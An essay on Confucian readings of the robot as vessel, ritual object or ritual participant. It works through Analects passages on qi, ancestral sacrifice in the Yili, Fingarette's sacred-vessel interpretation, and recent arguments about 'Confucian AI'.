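# Robots as Vessels, Ritual Objects or Ritual Participants in Confucian Thought

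## Vessels, rites and the exemplary person in early Confucian texts

Confucianism is the tradition of ethics, ritual and statecraft that grew up around the Chinese teacher Confucius (traditionally dated 551–479 BCE). Its early texts contain a great deal about objects that people make, though nothing about robots. These objects include a craftsman's tools, the bronze dishes in an ancestral temple, the tablet that marks a dead grandfather's place, and the figures that mourners put in a tomb. A few philosophers have recently used this material to ask what sort of thing a robot is and how people should behave toward it.

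The word *qi* 器, "vessel", means a made thing with a use, such as a pot or a tool, and in a person it means a particular capacity. (The *qi* 氣 that English readers may know as vital energy is a different word.) Confucius said that the exemplary person is not a vessel, and *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (Seok, 2024) reports that many Confucian scholars regard "Confucian AI" as an oxymoron for this reason. Yet Confucius also compared his student Zigong to a vessel used in sacrifice, which seems to be praise, or at least to rank him above an ordinary tool. If a robot is a vessel, it therefore matters which kind.

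### The texts

The main source is the *Analects* (*Lunyu*), about five hundred short passages in twenty books, most of them remarks by Confucius or exchanges with his disciples. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, describes the text as growing over two to three centuries and doubts that much of it reliably records Confucius's own words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* adds that writers began to take a keen interest in the *Analects* only in the late second and first centuries BCE, so other early collections of his sayings may be just as authoritative.

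The two vessel sayings come from different parts of the Analects. Eno treats Books III to VII as a relatively early core, which includes the comparison of Zigong to a sacrificial vessel in Book V but not the line in Book II that the exemplary person is not a vessel. Commentators often read the Book II line as background to the comparison in Book V. They may be right, but readers can't assume that one author wrote both and meant them to fit together.

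The *Mencius* is named after Confucius's most important early follower (traditionally 372–289 BCE) and consists largely of his conversations with rulers, disciples and rivals. His disciples probably contributed to it, and the present seven-book version comes from an editor of the second century CE. Mencius held that humaneness grows out of the compassion people already feel at another's distress. The *Xunzi*, a collection of essays associated with a philosopher of the third century BCE, emphasizes training instead, holding that people become good by submitting to ritual and study. A court librarian compiled it from a larger body of manuscripts in the first century BCE.

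The *Record of Rites* (*Liji*) is the most mixed of the four. Scholars of the Han dynasty (202 BCE–220 CE) gathered its forty-nine chapters of rules, explanations and anecdotes, some of them much older than the collection. Eno thinks that "Tan Gong", a chapter full of stories about funerals, probably took its complete form in the Han, though he suspects that at least one of its stories draws on an independent source that is clearer than the one behind the *Analects*. Puett, in *Combining the Ghosts and Spirits, Centering the Realm*, names the *Liji* as one of the three classics that did most to define ritual behaviour in later Chinese history. The other two are the *Zhouli* (Rites of Zhou) and the *Yili* (Rites and Ceremonies), which gives practical details such as where participants stand and who pours the wine.

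### Exemplary person, rites, humaneness, reverence

The term for the exemplary person, *junzi* 君子, literally means "ruler's son" and originally referred to a nobleman. In the Confucian school the title came to depend on conduct instead of birth, which is why Eno suggests translating it as "True Prince". The *junzi* is usually contrasted with the "small man", a person of narrow ethical vision.

The term *li* 禮 (rites) covers much more than the English word "ritual". Eno's list includes political protocol, court ceremony, village festivals, everyday etiquette and the way a person behaves when alone. Eno reads the old character as a ceremonial vessel full of offerings next to an altar stand. *Rituals and Their Imprint on Chinese Culture* (2023) notes that in the earliest divination texts the vessel half of the character mostly refers to containers for wine and liquor, and rarely to ritual. This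 etymology can't settle an ethical question, but it makes it harder to think of the implements as accessories added to the rite later.

Humaneness (*ren* 仁), the central virtue, means caring for other people and responding to them properly. The disciples repeatedly ask Confucius to define it, without success. He equates it with caring for others in one passage (12.22), explains it as overcoming oneself and returning to the rites in another (12.1), and in a third tells a disciple to treat the common people as if they were attendants at a sacrifice (12.2). Humaneness is therefore hard to separate from the rites. Many introductions note that the character combines "person" with "two" and conclude that the virtue is relational by definition. Eno is more careful, noting that manuscripts of the late fourth century BCE write the word as "body" over "heart/mind", although that may have been a local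 habit of southern scribes.

Reverence (*jing* 敬) is the attentive respect that a rite should express. Eno derives it from alertness, and says that it fuses a subordinate's attention to the task with respect for the superior who set it. Confucius cannot tolerate people who perform rites without it (3.26), and in the *Record of Rites* he prefers too much reverence to too much ritual. Early Confucians had no reason to separate attention from respect, since the person who attended closely to the cups was normally also the person who respected the ancestor. A robot would separate them, because it might track the position of every cup perfectly while it remained quite unclear whether it respected anyone. This application is an inference from Eno's gloss, and no early text supports it directly.

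### What "vessel" covers

The plainest use of *qi* is for a craftsman's tools. When Zigong asks about humaneness, Confucius answers that a craftsman who wants to do good work must first sharpen his tools (15.10). He then advises serving worthy ministers and befriending humane gentlemen, so other people occupy the position of the tools in this comparison. A tool here is something a person keeps in good order because the work depends on it, and the comparison is not treated as an insult.

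When applied to a person, "vessel" refers to capacity, which can be large or small. Confucius calls Guan Zhong, a famous chief minister of the state of Qi in the seventh century BCE, a small vessel, or in Eno's translation "a man of small capacities" (3.22). His listener suggests two charitable readings, first that Guan Zhong was frugal and then that he knew the rites. Confucius rejects the first because Guan Zhong kept three residences, and the second because he had a screen at his gate and a drinking platform in his house, as only the lord of a state should. Two later passages (14.16–17) praise Guan Zhong extravagantly for bringing the feudal lords together without using war chariots. The passages may have different authors. If they do belong together, then a person can be a very effective instrument of state and still be a small vessel because he lacks a sense of his proper place in the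 rites.

Elsewhere "vessel" is a verb. When the exemplary person employs others, he "vessels" them, which Eno renders as putting them only to tasks that they are fit to manage (13.25). The small man demands that they be able in everything. Treating people as vessels in this sense is considerate, because it means knowing what they can do and asking for no more. In a less kind joke about containers, Confucius calls the officials of his own day men one measures "by bucket or scoop" (13.20).

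The widest sense of "vessel" comes from the Appended Remarks, an early commentary that became part of the *Book of Changes*, a divination manual. *Yijing Xici shang*, the first part of that commentary, defines a vessel as whatever has taken physical form, and method as controlling and using things. A little further on, it contrasts the Way (*dao* 道), which is above form, with vessels, which are below form. Later philosophers often quoted this contrast. The Way is the pattern that things follow, and vessels are the concrete things. By this definition a robot is a vessel, but so are a mountain and a human body, and calling something a vessel in this sense implies nothing about how anyone should treat it. An argument about robots that relies on the word has to use one of the narrower senses, the tool or the limited capacity.

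### An ancestral sacrifice, step by step

Man-made objects mattered more in sacrifices to ancestors than in any other rite. The *Yili* describes a fairly modest sacrifice, in which an ordinary officer offers a pig to his dead father or grandfather.

The descendant acts as host and begins preparing days ahead. He has a diviner cast yarrow stalks to fix the date and then, three days before it, to choose a personator (*shi* 尸), the living person who will sit in the ancestor's place. The host visits the personator to invite him, and on the eve of the sacrifice he inspects the animal and checks that the vessels are clean. The host's position depends on descent. Confucius calls it toadying to sacrifice to spirits that are not one's own (2.24), and Eno explains that people had the right and the duty to sacrifice only to their own ancestors. Sending someone else doesn't work well either, because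 Confucius felt that a sacrifice he took no part in might as well not have happened (3.12).

On the morning of the rite, the household cooks pork, fish and dried game in three cauldrons and lays out a meal in the inner room of the temple, in front of a mat and an armrest for the spirit. Meat goes on stands, millet in covered bowls, and pickles and sauces in stemmed dishes. The vessels hold the food and keep the meal in its proper order, so a missing or misplaced dish is a fault in the rite.

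Some bronze vessels made several centuries before the *Yili* were specialised. *Shang Sacrificial Animals* cites inscriptions that identify one cauldron as a "sheep cauldron" and another as a "rabbit cauldron", and mentions a single set of twenty-five pieces. *Socializing with Ancestors* describes a bowl of about 1050 BCE that a military official commissioned in honour of his late father. Families sometimes buried such vessels with their owner so that he could keep giving banquets for his own ancestors. *Politics of Shang Ritual under the Zhou* discusses vessels inscribed with entreaties, which are addressed to an ancestor in the male line whenever they indicate an addressee. Inscribed vessels were therefore part of how the living communicated with the dead, as well as containers for food.

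The offerings bring worshippers and ancestors together. Eno says worshippers pictured their ancestors coming down in semi-corporeal form to share the food and drink. While the mat is still empty, an invocator, the officiant who speaks for the host, pours wine and announces the offering.

Some temples also had a spirit tablet (*zhu* 主), where the ancestor's spirit rested and received offerings. The *Yili* chapter on the officer's sacrifice doesn't mention one, apparently because of the officer's rank. A discussion of temple ranks at the Chinese Text Project lists three ancestral temples for an official and two for the rank below, and quotes a commentator who held that officials had no tablets.

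The personator comes in, washes his hands and sits down on the mat. He eats nine mouthfuls in three rounds. The host, the host's wife and the chief guest each offer him a cup of wine in turn. He drinks, offers the host a cup in return, and gives him a blessing along with a lump of millet, which the host tucks into his sleeve. A tablet cannot respond to the host in this way. When the invocator announces that the service is complete, the personator leaves, and the heir and a senior kinsman eat the remaining food.

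Placing a robot in this scene is speculative, since no early author considered it. A robot is easiest to imagine as a vessel, and next easiest as one of the minor attendants who carry and arrange things. Confucius's disciple Master Zeng remarks that ritual implements are a matter for functionaries (8.4), and a machine could presumably carry a dish. A robot in the ancestor's seat is harder to imagine, though a tablet can occupy that seat, so the occupant need not be alive. A robot seems unable to serve as host, because it has no ancestors to receive its offerings.

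### Three kinds of value, and five answers

The *Han Feizi*, a work from late in the Warring States period (which ended in 221 BCE), contains a story about Confucius at court. Someone serves him a peach, with a heap of millet to scrub it clean. He eats the millet first, and the attendants laugh. Confucius explains that millet is the most valued offering in sacrifices to the former kings and a peach ranks low, so it would be wrong to clean the peach with millet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people probably told such stories to make fun of him, and cites this one to show how ritual gave Confucius and his circle an alternative standard of value. Similarly, in the *Analects*, Confucius bows when given sacrificial meat but not when given a carriage with horses (10.15).

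The attendants valued the millet for its use in scrubbing, and Confucius valued it for its place in a rite. Neither valued it for its own sake, as Mencius thinks anyone would value a child about to fall into a well, regardless of the child's usefulness. Valuing something for its place in a rite is easy to confuse with valuing it for its own sake, because both can produce careful, respectful behaviour. The lamb in *Analects* 3.17 shows the difference. Zigong wants to do away with the lamb that the state of Lu offered at the new moon, and Confucius replies, "you begrudge the lamb, I begrudge the li". The lamb matters a great deal to Confucius as part of the rite, which is why he wants it killed.

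These labels are modern, but they help in sorting the answers one could give about robots:

- A robot is a mere vessel, a tool whose whole worth lies in what people can do with it.
- A robot can be like a sacrificial vessel, still an implement, but one that people should handle with reverence because of its place in a rite.
- A robot can stand in for the dead, as a tablet or a personator did, and receive what the living owe to someone who is absent.
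- A robot can be a partner in rites, with a role and obligations of its own.
- A robot in human form resembles the burial figures (*yong* 俑) that people placed in tombs to serve the dead, and nobody should have made such a likeness in order to use it.

Seok leans toward the fourth answer and wants designers to give AI systems particular roles and relationships, with matching duties. This is also the only one of the five answers that might lead to valuing a robot for its own sake, but that conclusion needs further argument, since having a role is still only having a place in a rite. The second and third answers do not depend on valuing the robot for its own sake. The fifth need not assign the robot any value, because it is a criticism of the people who made the robot and put it to work.

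## The view that a robot is a mere vessel

The saying behind this view, *Analects* 2.12, is *junzi bu qi* 君子不器, "the exemplary person is not a vessel". Confucius doesn't explain it or give an example, and no disciple asks him what he means. Translators interpret it differently. James Legge, the nineteenth-century missionary who translated the Chinese classics into English, wrote "The accomplished scholar is not a utensil", the version printed in *《论语》中所见“器”字* (2007), a list of the *Analects* passages that contain the word *qi*. "Scholar" makes the line advice about education, while "gentleman" and "tool", which other translators use, make it sound more like a remark about dignity.

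On this view, a robot is a vessel because it is made for a use, and the exemplary person is not a vessel. This argument establishes very little until someone explains what is wrong with being a vessel, and commentators have given different explanations for about two thousand years.

### What is wrong with being a vessel

An early explanation is that a vessel does only one job. Bao Xian, a scholar of the first century CE, commented that each vessel serves its own use, while the exemplary person can turn to anything. Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentary later candidates for the civil service examinations had to learn, kept this contrast and attributed the person's breadth to virtue. He wrote that vessels suit their own uses and cannot stand in for each other, but a person of complete virtue lacks nothing in his make-up, so his usefulness extends everywhere, beyond a single talent or art.

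Popular explanations of the saying that a gentleman is not an implement tend to mention his breadth but not its cause. *A Gentleman Is Not an Implement*, a short bilingual gloss in China Youth Daily, reads the saying as praise for "a man of broad knowledge". It also gives a second sense, that the gentleman looks beyond the craft of making implements to the principles behind it.

Confucius did not think that learning more skills brings anyone closer to being exemplary, so breadth cannot be the whole point of the vessel saying. In *Analects* 9.6 a high minister asks Zigong whether Confucius is a sage, since he can do so much. His skills ranged from fishing and shooting birds to ritual and music, according to Sun (2026), in *Annotations and Translations of "Lunyu Jizhu"*, a Japanese edition of Zhu Xi's commentary. When Confucius hears about the exchange, he explains that he had a low position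 when he was young, so he learned to do many menial things. He adds that the exemplary person does not need many skills. Wu and Yu (2019), in *“君子不器”的课程论阐释及传承延续*, a study of the vessel saying as a goal for teaching, suggest that he was thinking of his students, who might come to admire talent and neglect character.

Liu Zongzhou, a Confucian philosopher who died in 1645, went further. Hara, in *劉宗周『論語學案』卷一［爲政篇 二］訳注（３）*, translates Liu's comment on *Analects* 2.12 into Japanese and explains the allusions. Liu begins with famous feats of skill, including those of a man who kept juggling while a conspirator's envoy tried to recruit him for a murder, and a plasterer who could coat a ceiling in wide sleeves without getting mud on them. He then extends the list to the sage kings Yao and Shun governing the world, and calls all of it "vessel". The exemplary person, he suggests, embodies the whole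 of heaven and earth and runs one thread through it. The thread comes from 4.15, where Master Zeng identifies it as loyalty and reciprocity. For Liu, even someone with the greatest skill is still a vessel, because governing the world is still just something a person can do.

The German sociologist Max Weber wanted to explain why modern capitalism had arisen in Europe and not in China in his study of Confucianism and Daoism, first published in 1915 and known in English as *The Religion of China*. He read the saying with a different emphasis, taking it to mean that the cultivated man was an end in himself and never a means to some functional purpose. He thought this attitude explained why educated officials looked down on specialist training, administration by experts and the study of economics for profit. He contrasted them with the Puritan, who was glad to be God's tool and worked hard at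 one calling.

Weber, who relied on translations because he did not read Chinese, merges two complaints about specialists, that they are narrow and that, as specialists, they exist to serve somebody's purpose. Either complaint can easily apply without the other. A servant who does every job in the house is an instrument but isn't narrow, while a gentleman who cares only about his own calligraphy is narrow without being anyone's instrument.

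Wu and Yu keep the objection to people being instruments but drop most of the disdain for work. They describe a vessel as a means to particular, specialised ends, and say that the exemplary person must be more than that while still being useful. They want his practical value to rise into ethical value, so that he understands the principle in what he does and acts on it. This seems closer to the *Analects* than Weber's version, given that Confucius spent years looking for a ruler who would employ him.

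In *An Ethical Analysis of the Role of “Jun Zi Bu Qi”*, Li thinks that earlier interpreters who take the line to be about breadth haven't considered closely enough what vessels and exemplary persons are like, and that those who take it as a statement about moral character read too much into it. On Li's account, a vessel can only passively fill whatever role society has assigned to it. The exemplary person works out his role by examining his relationships and situation, and takes up its responsibilities without waiting to be given them.

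Li does not defend independence for its own sake. He contrasts the gentleman with the small man, who at the extreme murders his ruler or father to try to overturn the roles between them. A milder case is the disciple Fan Chi, who asked to learn farming and gardening. Confucius called him a small man, which Li connects with Fan Chi's lack of interest in self-cultivation and government. Fan Chi showed initiative, but on Li's account he applied it to the wrong thing.

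### The argument in steps

Seok reports the charge against "Confucian AI" without separating these readings. A reconstruction that leaves room for all of them looks like this:

1. Vessels have a certain property, X.
2. Robots have X.
3. Exemplary persons lack X.
4. Therefore no robot is an exemplary person.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. Step 1 explains why anyone would bring up vessels, but it doesn't show that robots are vessels, because two things can share a feature without being the same kind of thing. So even if the argument succeeds, it proves only that robots fall short of an ideal, not that they are mere tools.

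X can first be read in terms of breadth, as being good for only one thing. A welding arm or a robot vacuum cleaner plainly has X, and for a long time so did nearly every AI system. A chess program, for example, couldn't translate a letter. During that time, Step 2 was a safe generalisation about machines.

If X means existing for somebody else's purposes, step 2 depends on why robots are made and kept. A company designs a robot to do work that customers want done, a customer buys it for that work, and someone switches it off when it stops being useful. The exemplary person also serves a ruler or a family, but he has an aim of his own, to become a better person, and he would keep it if nobody employed him.

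A maker's purpose isn't enough to make something a mere instrument. Families in early China had strong practical reasons for wanting sons, who would support them in old age and carry on the ancestral sacrifices, and Mencius called having no descendants the worst way of failing one's parents (4A26). Yet nobody concluded that a son born for these reasons was a tool. A mere instrument must therefore be something with no ends except those its makers and users supply. Robots may well fit this description, but the fact that they are manufactured and sold doesn't show that they do.

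On Li's reading, being a vessel means passively filling an assigned role. Suppose a robot serves tea in a nursing home, and one of the residents has just learned of her brother's death. Confucius never ate his fill beside someone in mourning (*Analects* 7.9). A waiter with some cultivation would see that his role had changed for the moment to that of a visitor to a mourner, and he would change his manner and perhaps put the tray down. The robot offers her a biscuit at four o'clock, as scheduled. It carries out its assigned role perfectly well but can't tell that the role has changed.

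### General-purpose systems

On the breadth reading, step 2 can no longer be assumed. In 2026 one language model can translate classical Chinese, write and test software, explain a tax form and discuss a medical diagnosis, and engineers can connect one to a robot's cameras and motors. Many robots still do only one job, and a robot's body limits what it can do even when its software is general. But the claim that robots *as such* are good for only one thing is false, so it cannot support a conclusion about all robots.

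Describing the machine's function more broadly does not save the premise. A general-purpose model could be said to do only one thing, namely respond to inputs, just as a bucket does only one thing whether it holds water or millet. But an exemplary person could also be said to do only one thing, namely behave appropriately. A description loose enough to make step 2 true of the model therefore makes step 3 false.

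Zhu Xi offers a better defence. He thought that the exemplary person was useful everywhere *because* his virtue was complete, so someone who follows him can grant that a model has enormous breadth but deny that it is the relevant kind. Liu Zongzhou's comment counts even more strongly against the machine. If governing the world is "vessel", then so is any number of benchmark results, and adding skills only adds more vessels. The thread that Liu has in mind is loyalty and reciprocity, so a model doesn't have it merely because one neural network produces all of its skills. Both defences rest on virtue rather than breadth, and virtue needs its own discussion.

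A robot's range of skills does little to weaken the claim that it is an instrument, because skills don't show that it has purposes of its own. A kitchen knife that also works as a screwdriver and a torch is more useful to its owner but no closer to having such purposes. If anything, a wider range of skills makes a machine more of an instrument, because more people can put it to more uses. Relevant evidence would concern the robot's ends, for example that it cared about something its makers hadn't asked it to care about.

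The argument from passive roles also applies to general-purpose models. Li's exemplary person can take on unlimited roles and works out for himself which one the situation calls for. A general-purpose model can act as a tutor, lawyer or sympathetic friend, but it takes whichever role a user gives it. The tea robot would not respond any better to the bereaved resident if it could also play chess and speak Portuguese, because those abilities would not help it judge what the situation called for.

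Current systems nonetheless challenge this reading more than the others, through their apparent judgement rather than the range of tasks they can do. Suppose that the operator adds an instruction to be quiet around mourners. The robot now behaves well, but only because it is following the added instruction. Suppose instead that, without such an instruction, it infers from what the resident says that this is the wrong time to offer biscuits, and sits with her. Language models can already draw such inferences, at least in conversation. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, notes that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, set out its reasoning for users to read. A model that writes down several accounts of a situation and picks the most fitting one looks less passive than a vessel such as a bowl.

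This probably counts for something, with two reservations. First, the reasoning that a model displays need not match the process that produced its answer. Second, Li asks for more than a correct reading of the situation, since the exemplary person also takes the responsibilities of the role as his own. A defender of the mere-vessel view can say that the robot has identified the visitor's role without taking it on. That seems right about present systems, but a claim about commitment is much harder to verify than the old observation that a machine could do only one thing.

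### Most people fall short as well

Confucius said that he would never meet a sage and would be content to meet an exemplary person (*Analects* 7.26). He also denied that he had lived as one himself (7.33). Wu and Yu attribute such denials to modesty, but the standard was clearly demanding. He called his able student Zigong a vessel, and Wu and Yu quote Zhu Xi, who blamed this on too little effort and a lopsided natural endowment. If everything that isn't exemplary were a mere tool, nearly every human being would be one, including the child at the edge of Mencius's well, who has had no time for self-cultivation.

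The mere-vessel view therefore needs a further premise to separate robots from ordinary people. The natural candidate is that ordinary people *could* become exemplary, whereas robots could not. Wu and Yu offer good support for this premise, insisting that everyone can reach the ideal and that a person must first become a vessel in order to go beyond being one. They connect this with Confucius's remark that he studied what is below and reached what is above (14.35). What is below consists of knowledge and skills, which students can acquire through listening, memorising, imitation and repeated practice. What is above is grasping the principles that connect these skills and living by them.

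A language model could be said to have done a great deal of the lower study and none of the upper. Wu and Yu don't make this comparison, but their account of teaching gives a reason for it. They quote the *Book of Changes*, where the ignorant youth has to seek out the teacher rather than the other way round. On their account, Confucius could only invite his students to share his aim, and the invitation failed without a student's own awareness and desire to learn. Developers, by contrast, choose a model's training material, decide what counts as a good answer, and adjust the model until it gives such answers. If self-cultivation has to start from the learner's own wish to improve, this process contains none, however good the results are.

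That is probably the strongest ground for the view, but it has a flaw. Infants don't ask for instruction either. Their parents begin shaping them long before they can want anything as abstract as improvement, and the wish to learn, where it develops, is partly a product of that shaping. Some adults never develop it. Confucius ranked those who meet with difficulty and still refuse to learn as the lowest of the people (16.9), but he still counted them as people.

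Such a person seems to be more than a tool because he is a fellow human being, rather than because he might become exemplary. In *Analects* 18.6 Confucius says that he cannot flock with birds and beasts, and asks whom he should associate with if not other human beings. Wu and Yu cite this passage for the idea that humans are a single kind with feelings in common. Someone could exclude robots on that basis, but the argument would then rest on kinship instead of the saying about vessels. Nor does a lack of kinship show that robots are tools, since birds and beasts are also outside the human community and are not tools.

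### Is "Confucian AI" a contradiction?

Seok presents the charge of contradiction sympathetically before he rejects it. He interprets the vessel of Analects 2.12 as a confined and limited tool for delivering the *appearance* of virtue. He argues that Confucian virtue is not a programmed rule, so an "expert system" for virtue (a program that applies a stock of specialist rules) would miss what makes the exemplary person good. He adds an argument based on the work of Roger Ames, an influential interpreter of Confucian ethics, who treats a person as a locus of experiences that arise through particular roles and relationships. If Ames is right, and if running an algorithm isn't a way of being anyone's daughter or friend, then a computer cannot cultivate virtues that exist only between people.

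The philosopher Sor-hoon Tan, whose 2019 work Seok summarises, makes this last point specifically about AI. In her view, current systems lack human relationality, and a moral expert system without it serves only its users' computational and transactional needs. Seok also credits her with the claim that AI replaces dealings between people with dealings between people and machines, contrary to the Confucian picture of a good life. The first claim directly supports the mere-vessel view because it is about what the machine is. The second is about the machine's effect on its users, so it could be true of a machine that was much more than a vessel, and false of a simple tool that brought people together, such as a teapot.

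Seok answers that the charge assumes an outdated, top-down way of building moral machines, in which engineers write general rules into a system, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Such rules conflict with each other and handle exceptions badly. Seok prefers to work from the bottom up, with systems that learn what their relationships require. He complains that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini deal with users in a "generic and anonymous fashion", so he wants developers to give them roles such as adviser or companion. One objection is that this is too difficult, since even humans struggle with the Confucian virtues. Seok grants that perfect virtue would be very hard to build into a machine at present, but he thinks developers could train a system to recognise the duties of its role and form suitable dispositions as it deals with people.

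The case against rules is good, but it doesn't remove the contradiction. Seok defines "Confucian AI" in two ways, as a system that exemplifies Confucian virtues and as an approach to designing ethical AI. The critics' charge applies only to the system. Nobody thinks it contradictory for an engineer to take design ideas from Confucius, and Seok's most convincing points support doing so. He is much more tentative about whether a machine could have the virtues. He ends by leaving open whether the Confucian heart-mind is computational at all and whether a machine could learn its feelings and inner dedication.

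His proposal also conflicts with Li's reading of the line. Seok asks how an AI system can be *given* its social roles, but for Li, a vessel is precisely something that passively fills a role others assign. A companion robot with a carefully specified role might still be a vessel, though a better one than an anonymous chatbot. Seok could fairly reply that people don't choose to be sons or younger sisters either, and that what counts is how they take up the role afterwards. But then he has to show that the machine takes up its role, and not just that someone designed the role for it.

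More personal service does not answer Tan's argument either. Chatbots that remember a user's earlier conversations have become common since Seok wrote, so "anonymous" describes them less well than it did. A system that remembers someone's birthday and her quarrel with her sister can meet her needs more precisely, but if Tan is right, it still only meets needs.

Di Toro, by contrast, draws a practical conclusion from the same four characters. She starts from the ethical norms for AI that a Chinese government committee issued in 2021, which call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness". She connects this with *Analects* 13.23, where the exemplary person is in harmony with others without conforming to them. This harmony takes self-discipline and openness to difference, so she argues that both humans and machines should draw inspiration from the exemplary person. He is "not a tool" because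 he is imbued with morality, so she concludes that AI should also receive some form of moral instruction. She cites the philosopher JeeLoo Liu, who proposes that programmers set up an environment in which a machine can learn to act in an ethically permissible way.

The argument from "the exemplary person is not a tool" to "AI needs moral instruction" is missing a premise. If morality is what raises a person above a tool, then instructing a machine would raise it only if the machine could come to have morality, which is the point in dispute. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian whom Di Toro also discusses, denies that ethics can emerge from data, so he wants a human being to stay in the decision process. His objection does not defeat a more modest version of Di Toro's conclusion, that a machine working among people should behave permissibly whether or not it is a vessel, much as a craftsman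 should keep his tools sharp. Liu's phrase requires only permissible behaviour, which a mere vessel could provide.

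## The view that a robot can be honoured like a sacrificial vessel

Early Chinese worshippers held ceremonies for some of the vessels in their temples. This went beyond the care a craftsman gives his chisels because his work depends on them. If a robot could belong with those vessels, people would have a reason to treat it with reverence even though it was still only an implement.

This idea starts from *Analects* 5.4. Zigong asks Confucius to describe him, and Confucius calls him a vessel. When Zigong asks which vessel, Confucius names a *hulian* 瑚璉, which Eno translates as "a vessel of ancestral sacrifice", and the conversation ends there.

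According to Bao Xian, a *hulian* held millet in the ancestral temple and was among the most precious vessels there. He thought *hu* and *lian* were the Xia and Shang dynasties' names for it, which would make the type ancient by Confucius's time, under the Zhou. Both characters contain the element for jade, so some English translations have Confucius call Zigong a jade vessel.

### Two readings of the comparison

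Zhu Xi read the exchange as qualified praise. In the passage just before it, Confucius calls another disciple, Zijian, an exemplary person. Zhu Xi supposed that Zigong noticed this and wanted to know how he measured up. He took Confucius's answer to mean that Zigong had not yet got beyond being a vessel, though a valuable one.

This fits what Confucius says about Zigong elsewhere. He tells a powerful minister that Zigong has understanding and would have no difficulty in government (6.8). But when Zigong claims not to do to others what he wouldn't want done to himself, Confucius replies that Zigong hasn't reached that level (5.12). Zigong also admits that he understands two things when he hears one, whereas his fellow disciple Yan Hui understands ten (5.9). The comparison may also be partly a joke, since Zigong's names mean "bestow" and "present as tribute", and a *hulian* is a dish for presenting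 things.

Herbert Fingarette, an American philosopher, thought the passage had a much deeper meaning. In *Human Community as Holy Rite* (1966) he complained that twentieth-century readers had largely ignored the role of the holy in Confucius's teaching. He developed the point in his 1972 book *Confucius: The Secular as Sacred*, which ends with a chapter on the holy vessel.

Fingarette drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances are acts. For example, saying "I promise" in the right circumstances is making a promise. Fingarette thought that rites work in a similar way, since people who perform them properly together bring about something that none of them could bring about by force. He argued that a sacrificial vessel is sacred because of its part in the ceremony. The jade and carving can't make it sacred, because an equally expensive pot in a kitchen isn't sacred,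 and neither can its usefulness, because a plain pot holds grain just as well.

Fingarette applied the same reasoning to people. A person has dignity through taking part in rites, which for him include ordinary courtesies as well as sacrifices. Self-cultivation prepares someone for this as carving and polishing prepare a vessel, but the ceremony matters most. No god or spirit has to live in the vessel or the person. *Reverence, the Spiritual, and the Sacred in Confucianism*, a post on a blog about Chinese philosophy, traces this feature of Fingarette's reading to the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Durkheim contrasted the sacred with the profane, which allowed Fingarette to say that something secular could also be sacred.

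Fingarette reconciles his reading with the line that the exemplary person is not a vessel (2.12) by distinguishing between kinds of vessel. An ordinary utensil, unlike the exemplary person, gets its worth from a purpose outside itself, such as carrying water. A sacrificial vessel has no comparable outside purpose, so calling someone a sacrificial vessel doesn't reduce him to a means. On this reading, the second question changes the first answer from a put-down to a statement about where Zigong's dignity comes from.

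### How well Fingarette's reading holds up

Confucius doesn't draw this distinction, though it is reasonable. *Analects* 2.12 makes no exception for temple vessels, and in Book V he never explains why a *hulian* is precious. Eno notes only that the vessel's sacred character is in tension with 2.12. The two sayings may have different authors, so the tension may not need resolving.

Another comparison from the same early part of the *Analects* supports Zhu Xi's reading. Confucius says of the disciple Zhonggong that if the calf of a plough ox has a sorrel coat and fine horns, the spirits of the mountains and rivers would not refuse it, even if people hesitated to sacrifice it (6.6). Eno infers that Zhonggong came from a humble family. Confucius seems to mean that a talented man deserves high office regardless of his birth. He compares Zhonggong to a sacrificial animal because the animal is fit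 for an important occasion, and probably compares Zigong to a sacrificial dish for the same reason, so neither remark looks like a theory of human dignity.

The theory itself has a worse problem. If people get their worth from ceremony, it is hard to explain the worth of someone who can't take part in one, such as a newborn baby or a patient in a coma. Bad ceremonies are also a problem. Shang dynasty kings sacrificed human beings to their ancestors, and each victim had an essential part in the rite. Fingarette could answer that a rite which treats people this way isn't a true rite, but he would then need a standard for judging rites that doesn't come from ceremony.

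Slingerland's *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability* places Fingarette's interpretation among several Western models that clarify parts of the *Analects* but leave something out. One likely omission in Fingarette's case is character. Confucius asks what a man who isn't humane could do with the rites (3.3), which is an odd question if taking part in them is what gives a person worth.

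These objections, however, concern human dignity, such as that of a person in a coma, and don't apply to a vessel like the *hulian*. Fingarette convincingly explains why worshippers revered certain dishes and not others, and an argument for honouring robots needs only that part of his account. A robot might matter because of its place in a rite, even if human dignity rests on something else. Fingarette was writing about Confucius, not machines, so applying his argument to robots is an inference.

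### How vessels store rites

The *Zuozhuan*, an early history of the centuries before and during Confucius's lifetime, describes a case in which such objects went to the wrong person. In 589 BCE, the second year of Duke Cheng of Lu, the state of Wei lost a battle against Qi, and an officer named Zhongshu Yuxi rescued the Wei commander. Wei offered him a town as a reward. He turned it down and asked instead to hang his bells in the arrangement reserved for a feudal lord and to come to court with a lord's ornaments on his horses, and Wei agreed.

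The history then gives Confucius's opinion, though he was born nearly forty years later and could only have heard about the affair. He thought that it would have been better to give the man more towns. Vessels and titles are the two things that a ruler must never lend, by which he meant letting people use them without being entitled to them. He gives his reasons as a series of steps:

- Titles create trust.
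- Trust protects the vessels.
- Vessels store the rites.
- The rites put what is right into practice.
- Doing what is right produces benefit.
- Benefit keeps the people at peace.

A ruler who lends vessels and titles is therefore giving away the government, and he will lose the state along with it.

"Vessel" here includes bells and harness as well as dishes. A set of bells stores a rite because visitors can tell the owner's rank from how the bells hang, and so know how to behave toward him. If officers start hanging their bells like lords, visitors can no longer tell. On Confucius's account, Zhongshu Yuxi and the government of Wei did more harm, without damaging the bells, than if they had melted them down.

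The *Record of Rites* applies the same idea to sacrifices. In Legge's translation, *The Lĩ Kĩ*, a man of rank who offers a large animal acts properly, but an ordinary officer who offers one commits "an act of usurpation". The chapter then mentions the carved grain dishes of Guan Zhong, the chief minister whom Confucius called a small vessel. The dishes served the same purpose as a *hulian*. The carving no doubt made them more beautiful, but it made his sacrifice worse because it was too grand for a minister.

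The title of that chapter, *Liqi*, combines the words for rites and vessel. Its opening, in *Book VIII. The Lî Khî or Rites in the Formation of Character*, describes the rites themselves as instruments that form people's characters, removing what is perverse and increasing what is beautiful. So the rites that vessels preserve also shape the people who use those vessels.

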